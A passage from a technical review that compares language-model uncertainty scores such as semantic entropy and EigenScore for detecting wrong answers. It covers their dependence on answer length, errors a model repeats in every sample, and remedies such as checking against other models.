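| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length of one answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
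| Average length of the samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |
| Spread of the samples' lengths | 0.711 | 0.675 | 0.556 | 0.530 |

For both Llama and Mistral, EigenScore outperforms semantic entropy when answers are marked with ROUGE-L but does worse when they are marked with GPT-4o-mini. Under ROUGE-L, the length of a single answer outperforms every other score in the table. Under GPT-4o-mini, EigenScore is ahead of the best length baseline by only 0.006 for Llama and 0.011 for Mistral, while semantic entropy is ahead of it by 0.080 and 0.067.

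Including five example answers in the prompt encouraged shorter answers and narrowed most of the gaps between the two markers. EigenScore still beat semantic entropy under ROUGE-L, but under GPT-4o-mini it had AUROCs of 0.747 for Llama and 0.694 for Mistral, below semantic entropy's 0.773 and 0.732. The best length baselines had 0.751 and 0.713, higher than EigenScore and within about 0.02 of semantic entropy. Picking the best of three baselines after seeing the results slightly overstates their performance, but I would still want any new score to beat them clearly.

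The paper's abstract reports drops of up to 45.9% when a language model marks the answers. The largest drop is for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the drop by the lower figure, but as a share of the starting value it is 31%. EigenScore fell from 0.873 to 0.669 on the same questions, a drop of 30.4% by the paper's method and 23% of the starting value. The share of the original advantage over chance (0.5) that each method lost is more informative. Perplexity lost 76% of its advantage and EigenScore lost 55%.

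In a further experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding any claims. The AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. They don't name the uncertainty score, though the starting value matches that of perplexity under ROUGE-L. Padding can therefore improve a test result, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of EigenScore's performance comes from length.

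### What a correlation with length can show

EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral. For semantic entropy the figures were 0.436 and 0.631.

EigenScore is probably sensitive to length because it rises with the number of differently worded answers among the ten, and a model rarely words a long answer the same way twice. If a model picks its preferred token with probability 0.95 at every step, it produces its preferred two-token answer in 90% of samples but its preferred twenty-token answer in only 36%. Semantic entropy is less sensitive to length because an accurate entailment judge ignores rewording, but a longer answer has more room for an extra detail that breaks mutual entailment.

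A score that correlates strongly with length may still measure something else. When GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, wrong ones tended to be longer than right ones, so any score that detects errors should correlate somewhat with length. Janiak and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer because models elaborate to keep them coherent and because early mistakes lead to further ones. Refusals may also contribute, since they count as wrong and are usually longer than a name or a date. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 Natural Questions.

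However, errors alone can't explain a correlation near 0.9 between EigenScore and length. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and the lengths of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If length has an AUROC of 0.644, as it did for Mistral, even a perfect error detector would have a correlation of only about 0.25 with length. One possible explanation for the rest is that a model writes longer answers when it is unsure, in which case length and EigenScore would both reflect uncertainty.

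*The First Token Knows* (2026) checks more carefully whether a confidence score computed from a single answer tracks answer length. It removes the linear effect of correctness from both the score and the length before correlating them. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation for Llama shrank from −0.16 to −0.02. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained. This adjustment tests whether the score still follows length among equally correct answers. A more useful test for error detection would be whether the score still predicts errors among answers of equal length.

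The published averages allow a rough estimate of that. Let $u$ be the uncertainty score, $\ell$ the answer length, and $e$ the error label, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The correlation between score and error with length held fixed is

$$r_{ue\cdot\ell}=\frac{r_{ue}-r_{u\ell}\,r_{e\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{u\ell}^2)(1-r_{e\ell}^2)}}.$$

Under the same bell-curve assumption, the AUROC values from GPT-4o-mini's marking can be converted into correlations with error, which gives these estimates:

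| Score and model | Correlation with error | With length held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| EigenScore, Llama | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Semantic entropy, Mistral | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| EigenScore, Mistral | 0.27 | 0.11 |

After controlling for answer length, semantic entropy keeps most of its relation to error, while EigenScore loses about a third of its relation for Llama and 60% for Mistral. On these figures, length accounts for much of EigenScore's relation to error, but not all of it. The estimate is fragile because real answer lengths don't follow a bell curve and Janiak and colleagues don't say which prompts their correlations come from.

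### Newer comparisons

A larger benchmark puts the two scores in the opposite order. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 methods on 17 datasets that include question answering, summarisation, mathematics and code. GPT-4o-mini marked the responses, and the researchers excluded refusals. These are some of the AUROC values averaged over all the datasets:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
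|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.603 | 0.621 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore | 0.623 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.653 | 0.692 | 0.609 | 0.627 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.686 |

EigenScore scores 0.02 to 0.03 higher than semantic entropy for every model, but perplexity scores higher than both. The best supervised classifier trained on hidden states reached 0.784 for Llama-3.1-8B, so hidden states contain far more information about errors than EigenScore extracts.

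Most of EigenScore's lead over semantic entropy comes from the two sets of school maths problems. On the question-answering sets alone, its average lead ranges from −0.006 to 0.014, depending on the model. Semantic entropy did little better than chance on GSM8K, with AUROC values of 0.50 to 0.55, probably because the method compared whole worked solutions. It had done far better on GSM8K when Pishehvar and colleagues clustered only the extracted answers.

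Li and colleagues use modified versions of both scores. They compute EigenScore from last-layer hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues used the last token at a middle layer and found that this worked better. For semantic entropy, Li and colleagues use five samples and a RoBERTa model as the entailment judge. They weight each sample by its probability and do not mention length normalisation.

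Without length normalization, a single sample can dominate the entropy estimate. When the log-probabilities of two contradictory answers differ by 5, the more probable one gets 99.3% of the weight, and the entropy is 0.04 rather than the 0.69 given by equal weights. Differences of that size are more likely between long answers.

The benchmark also uses the test data to decide whether a high or a low value of each score indicates an error. A score that ranks answers the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.35, would appear as 0.65. Anyone using such a score on new questions would first need labelled examples to learn its direction. The benchmark has no length baseline either, so its results are useful for comparing these implementations but don't show how much of their performance comes from answer length.

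Other recent results depend heavily on the test. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, and 0.825 for the best run of a rival method that combines it with 30 other features. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports much better results for simple agreement. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model answered each of 1,500 short factual questions 16 times. The share of samples that matched an answer had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for the model's stated confidence and 0.596 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. But the same model also evaluated the answers, so its mistakes could affect both the score and the marking, as Santilli and colleagues warn.

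### A test with length held fixed

The most direct way to settle the matter is to compare right and wrong answers of the same length. A length-matched AUROC would keep only the pairs whose lengths fall in the same narrow range:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{matched}}=P(u_{\text{wrong}}>u_{\text{right}}\mid \text{same length range})$$

A score based only on word count would have an AUROC of about 0.5. The pairs should also match on the average and spread of the ten samples' lengths, because the spread alone had an AUROC of 0.751 for Llama when the prompt included examples. People should grade the answers, and the test should include both the original EigenScore and discrete semantic entropy.

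Matching can't rule out every other difference between the answers, so researchers should also edit the samples directly. They could start with ten answers that all name Paris and make two edited versions. In the first, they would add different phrases to some answers, changing the length and wording but not the claim. In the second, they would replace "Paris" with "Rome" in half the answers, which changes the claim and hardly affects the length. To compute EigenScore, they would run the edited text through the model again to get its hidden states. A score that tracks meaning should rise much more in the second version than in the first.

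If EigenScore's matched AUROC fell close to 0.5, a user could count words instead and save most of the computation. The user would need to check this for each model and prompt, because the spread of answer lengths worked well for Llama with examples in the prompt but had an AUROC of only 0.530 for Mistral without them.

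## Whether agreement shows that an answer is right

A score that passed the length-matched test would measure agreement in meaning, but answers can agree and still be wrong. LLaMA-7B, for example, gave the same wrong answer about the Stanley Cup ten times.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use errors of this kind to argue against these methods in general. They argue that the mainstream uncertainty methods for language models are unsupervised clustering algorithms, which group data without labels for the correct groups. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly, while the eigenvalue score of Lin and colleagues does so implicitly, since it counts clusters when every similarity is 0 or 1. A clustering algorithm can measure how tight its groups are and how far apart they lie, but neither measurement shows that a group matches anything outside the data. Likewise, ten matching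 answers show that the model answers consistently, but the calculation uses no facts about the world. The critics conclude that these scores create a false sense of safety, because the errors that go undetected are the ones that look most reliable.

They extend the argument to P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. Their evidence is a plot of Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states on multiple-choice science questions, in which answers with high P(True) are separated from those with low P(True). This is weak evidence, because such a plot would separate answers by almost anything the model computes from its hidden states, including a sound judgement of truth.

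Chen, Da and colleagues also listed the 30% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The lists for semantic entropy and P(True) had 37% of their questions in common, compared with the 30% expected for two random lists. The researchers treat this low overlap as a sign of instability. It also suggests that the two methods measure largely different things, which counts against the claim that all these methods are basically the same. One method's failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean the other will fail.

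The objection is harder to dismiss for sampled answers. A good AUROC doesn't resolve it, because the average can hide a small group of errors that the score always misses. The critics would instead let the method wrongly flag only a very small share of right answers, such as 0.1%, and report how many errors it still catches. They borrow this test from privacy research, where an attack that reliably identifies 0.1% of the people in a data set counts as a serious breach.

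Semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model repeats in every sample. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) ran eight open-weight models on 6,000 questions, including trivia, school maths and multiple-choice exams. A rule that flagged an answer unless all ten samples agreed caught 81% of the errors, but by my arithmetic from the published rates it also flagged about 18% of the right answers. For the other 19% of errors, all ten samples agreed, so the entropy was zero and no threshold could catch them without flagging every answer.

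Still, an imperfect filter can be useful. In the same test, 6.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 22.5% of all answers. That error rate may be acceptable for a quiz but is clearly too high for a drug dose. The comparison with privacy is imperfect, because a leak harms someone who would otherwise have been safe, while an error that gets past the filter would have reached the user anyway. The critics' worry applies when the filter makes users less careful.

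Chen, Da and colleagues also object that the scores depend on settings such as temperature, and want researchers to report performance over a range of them. That is sensible, but their proposed temperature range starts at zero, where every sample is identical and any method based on sampling must fail. Including that end of the range would penalise a method for a setting nobody would choose.

### Wrong answers that never change

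Tan and colleagues measured how much worse detection gets when a model repeats its mistakes. They built separate test sets for the two kinds of error and paired each with right answers. Four models answered questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions, which gives eight combinations. The table shows the range of AUROC values over all eight:

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
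|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Classifier on hidden states, same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Classifier on hidden states, other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained methods on ordinary errors and the worst on self-consistent ones. A self-consistent error with zero entropy can at best tie with a right answer, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. If 80% of right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.40. A perfect entailment judge could raise that figure to at most 0.5 by merging more paraphrases of right answers. Two of the eight values are slightly above 0.5, which can happen if the ten samples used to compute the score are different from the fifteen used to define the errors.

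Larger models may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors and ordinary errors for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Ordinary errors fell sharply with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. If a small model makes 100 self-consistent errors and 400 ordinary ones, and a large model makes 100 of each, checking agreement misses a fifth of the small model's errors but half of the large model's. These models date from 2024, so the trend may have changed since.

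The cause is also unclear. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes, but test neither. Chen, Da and colleagues attribute it to training on human preferences, which they think rewards an authoritative tone whether or not the answer is accurate.

### Right answers that differ

Sampled answers can also disagree when all of them are correct. If a model is asked repeatedly for a piece by Beethoven, it may correctly name a different one each time, and discrete semantic entropy then reaches its maximum. Researchers call variation due to the question itself *aleatoric* uncertainty and variation due to gaps in what the model has learned *epistemic* uncertainty.

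*Entropy Is Not Enough* (2025) argues that existing methods work well only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty. It introduces two sets of questions for which the true probability of each answer is known, and reports that current methods perform close to random on ambiguous questions. Known probabilities allow a stricter test than marking one answer right or wrong. If the true split between two answers is 60 to 40, a model that reproduces it exactly has an entropy of 0.67, while a model that gives the first answer 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06. Judged by entropy, the second model appears more reliable, although its distribution is far from the true one.

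Agreement may be a less reliable sign of correctness when a question has several right answers than when its wording is ambiguous. *MAQA* (2024) tests its own general-knowledge questions and AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. On both sets, AUROC was lower for questions with several answers than for those with one, but the drop was much larger on MAQA's own questions. *MAQA* suggests that the drop was smaller on AmbigQA because most of its questions, as worded, still call for one answer.

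Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, try to measure how much of the spread comes from a missing detail in the question. Their example is "Who won the race?", which doesn't specify the race. Suppose there were two races, won by Smith and Jones, and a model gives each name half the time, for an entropy of 0.69. The method writes clarified versions of the question and has the model answer each one. If the model knows both results, its answers to each version agree, so the whole 0.69 came from the missing detail. If it was guessing, its answers to each version still split evenly, so none of the 0.69 came from the missing detail. A further term measures disagreement between models, which the method counts as ignorance.

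On 1,971 AmbigQA questions, total semantic entropy distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only about 0.52. The part of the entropy due to missing detail did somewhat better, at 0.60 to 0.67. The 0.52 means that answers to ambiguous questions were hardly more scattered than answers to clear ones. Models may often settle on one reading without mentioning the other. The samples then agree even though the model may be answering a question the user didn't ask.

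Other answers differ because one is more specific. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, use two verdicts that semantic entropy throws away, one-way entailment and contradiction. They first form clusters by mutual entailment and draw an arrow from each cluster to any more general one that it entails. A cluster with no arrow pointing to it is one of the most specific answers. Each of these collects its own probability and that of everything it entails, and the method rescales the totals to add up to 1. If $H$ is the entropy of the result and $d$ is the share of pairs among the most specific answers that contradict each other, the score is

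$$\mathrm{LGU}=(1+d)\,H.$$

With an ideal judge and two equally frequent answers, the formula gives these values:

| Answers | Semantic entropy | Logical-graph score |
|---|---|---|
| "1 October 1998" and "1998" | 0.69 | 0 |
| "Moonlight Sonata" and "Fifth Symphony" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The method handles the date and the year well. It also scores two compatible pieces of music lower than two conflicting dates, but only because it raises the score for the dates. The pieces keep their full entropy, so ten different pieces would score 2.30, well above the two dates. Dong and colleagues report the best average rank over four question sets and eight models, with AUROC gains over semantic entropy of up to 7.1% on questions whose answers are logically related. They explicitly set aside ambiguous questions.

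### What share of errors is consistent

Farquhar and colleagues can reply to the critics that they claim to detect only confabulations and explicitly exclude systematic errors. They also argue that confabulations must be a main class of error, because a score that can detect only confabulations still predicts errors in general fairly well.

That argument allows a rough calculation. If a share $c$ of wrong answers is self-consistent, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the values for the two kinds of error:

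$$A=c\,A_{\text{consistent}}+(1-c)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

Semantic entropy averaged 0.46 and 0.88 in the tests by Tan and colleagues, and 0.79 overall in those by Farquhar and colleagues. These figures put $c$ at about a fifth. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two studies used different models, temperatures and judges, but it supports the defenders. The other four-fifths aren't necessarily all arbitrary, because the strict definition also puts nearly consistent errors in that group.

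Chejarla comes closest to counting consistent errors directly, finding that 19% of errors were unanimous across ten samples at a temperature of 0.8. The match with the calculation may be a coincidence. Short answers were compared by exact matching, which counted every rewording as a disagreement and so missed some consistent errors. Also, about half of the wrong greedy answers came from Natural Questions, where the models were right only 26% of the time. When a model's greedy answer was wrong, a fresh sample repeated it 72% to 77% of the time on the two multiple-choice exams, but only 41% to 46% of the time on the other four sets.

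A user needs to know the share of unanimous answers that are wrong, which can be calculated from results in *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025). For Qwen3-8B, 44% of unanimous answers were wrong on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese, and 25% on TriviaQA. For ERNIE-21B, a model from Baidu, the figures were 23% and 14%. All four are more than twice the 6.3% in Chejarla's tests, which included easier questions. Trusting unanimous answers can therefore be fairly safe on one set of questions and wrong nearly half the time on another.

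None of these figures covers the strongest closed models. To find out how many of their errors are consistent, researchers would need to collect wrong answers to questions with carefully checked references, then sample each question many more times at the temperature people use in practice. Ten samples are too few, because even if all ten agree, other answers could still have a total probability of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Fifty matching samples lower that limit to 6%. If the share of errors that are consistent is near 20%, estimating it to within three percentage points takes about 700 wrong answers, and a model that errs on a tenth of the questions would have to answer about 7,000 to produce that many. People should judge which answers match, and the results should show how often each wrong answer recurs instead of sorting errors into two classes.

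### Evidence from inside the model

One repair, from Ma and colleagues, uses *logits*, the token scores that go into softmax, to detect doubt that the sampled text doesn't show. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get exactly the same probabilities as three with scores of 12, 11 and 10. Ma and colleagues argue that high logits indicate that training covered the topic well, so discarding their level loses evidence about what the model knows.

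Their score, Semantic Energy, sorts $n$ samples into clusters as usual. For an answer in cluster $C$, it averages the logits $z$ of the chosen tokens over each sample's $T_i$ tokens, adds up the averages within the cluster and reverses the sign:

$$U=-\frac1n\sum_{i\in C}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}z(x^{(i)}_t)$$

Lower energy means more confidence. Two questions with unanimous answers both have an entropy of zero. But if the average logit is 20 for the first and 12 for the second, their energies are −20 and −12, so the second answer looks more doubtful.

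Across all questions, the new score raised AUROC by 3 to 6 percentage points over semantic entropy. On questions where all the sampled answers agreed, entropy gives 0.5 by definition, and the new score reached 0.59 to 0.67. This is better than chance, but far too low for a user to rely on when deciding which unanimous answers to trust. Ma and colleagues didn't compare the score with average token probability, which also varies between unanimous questions, so logits may add little to ordinary probabilities. They concede that logits are not strictly energies, because the training objective doesn't fix their scale.

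Clustered self-assessment presents the clusters to the model as options and prompts it to judge between them. This could help when the samples disagree, since the model can compare "KRAS G12C" with "KRAS G12D" directly instead of producing one of them at random. When the model repeats the same error in every sample, there is only one cluster, so it can only judge whether that answer is true. P(True) uses the same test, and its AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.53 to 0.75. Adding "none of these" as an option would let the model reject the answer, but it would still have to detect a mistake that it makes every time.

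### Evidence from other models

Different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore run the answer through a second model, train a classifier on that model's hidden states, and combine its output with that of a classifier on the original model. On self-consistent errors, the combination raised AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when training and test questions came from the same set.

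The gain depends on the size of the second model. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original classifier had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the model. Adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879, but that model's classifier alone reached 0.874. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination did not use the original model. A large second model seems to help mainly because it contains more knowledge, and anyone who can run it might prefer to use its answer instead. The method also requires answers already marked right or wrong.

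Chejarla gets a similar benefit without training. The procedure keeps the model's greedy answer and checks it against other greedy answers that come by a different route. One check puts the question to the same model in another form, for example with the options in reverse order or with a request to write out the equations first. Another puts it to a model of similar size from a different company. A system acts on the answer only if every check agrees with it, and otherwise passes the question to a person. The table gives average AUROC values, with each model's stated confidence used to break ties:

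| Method | Calls | AUROC | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from one model | 10 | 0.829 | $0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples from each of two models | 10 | 0.846 | $0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, two samples from one model and one from another | 3 | 0.849 | $0.21 |
| Greedy answer, other prompt, other model | 3 | 0.852 | $0.21 |
| The same, plus the other model with the other prompt | 4 | 0.869 | $0.28 |

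Using three calls scored 2.3 points higher than ten-sample semantic entropy, and using four scored 4.0 points higher, at less than half the cost. On CommonsenseQA, which Chejarla added after finalizing the design, the gains were 4.9 and 7.1 points. Most of the gain comes from using a second model rather than from the checking procedure, since semantic entropy improves almost as much when its samples come from two models. Replacing exact matching with an NLI model on the short-answer questions hardly changed the comparison.

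The effect on consistent errors is smaller than one would expect from the AUROC values. The three-call rule let 16% of errors through, compared with 19% for ten unanimous samples, while acting on a slightly larger share of questions. Two models can also make the same mistake. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, when the first model was wrong, the second gave the same wrong answer 44% of the time. If the second model's errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the figure would be about 6%. Some questions are hard for every model, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error.

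### What written reasoning changes

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that this makes answers more accurate but the remaining errors harder to detect. On MMLU, chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's reasoning-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B from 55% to 77%. The AUROC for detecting errors from the probability the model gave to its chosen option fell from 0.72 to 0.64.

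When a model reasons before answering, the probability it gives its final answer in a single run can overstate how consistently it reaches that answer. Suppose its reasoning leads to answer A in 60% of runs and to answer B in the rest. By the time the model writes its answer, the reasoning has nearly determined it, so the probability is close to 1 in both cases. Ten complete runs would still split about six to four. Methods that sample several complete responses should therefore be less affected by this problem than methods that use one run.

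The evidence that consistency-based methods hold up better under reasoning prompts is mixed. Cheng and colleagues tested eight detection methods with three kinds of reasoning prompt, four models and four question or summary datasets, each marked in two ways. Reasoning prompts lowered AUROC in 440 of the 768 comparisons, an average of 55 out of 96 for each method. Cheng and colleagues describe consistency-based methods as more robust, but AUROC fell in 48 comparisons for EigenScore, 56 for the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT and 68 for the prompted version. These counts don't show how large the changes were, and the tests didn't include semantic entropy.

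Sampling can turn up the correct answer even when a model states high certainty in a wrong one. In one example, a model gave a wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0 after it wrote out its reasoning. The correct title, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of the 15 answers sampled for EigenScore.

Reasoning can also lower AUROC by changing which errors are left, so a lower AUROC doesn't prove that reasoning hides the signs of error. Suppose a fifth of a model's errors are self-consistent, and reasoning corrects half of the other errors but none of the self-consistent ones. The self-consistent share then rises to a third. Given the average AUROC values from Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy's AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.74, although the method would detect each kind of error as well as before.
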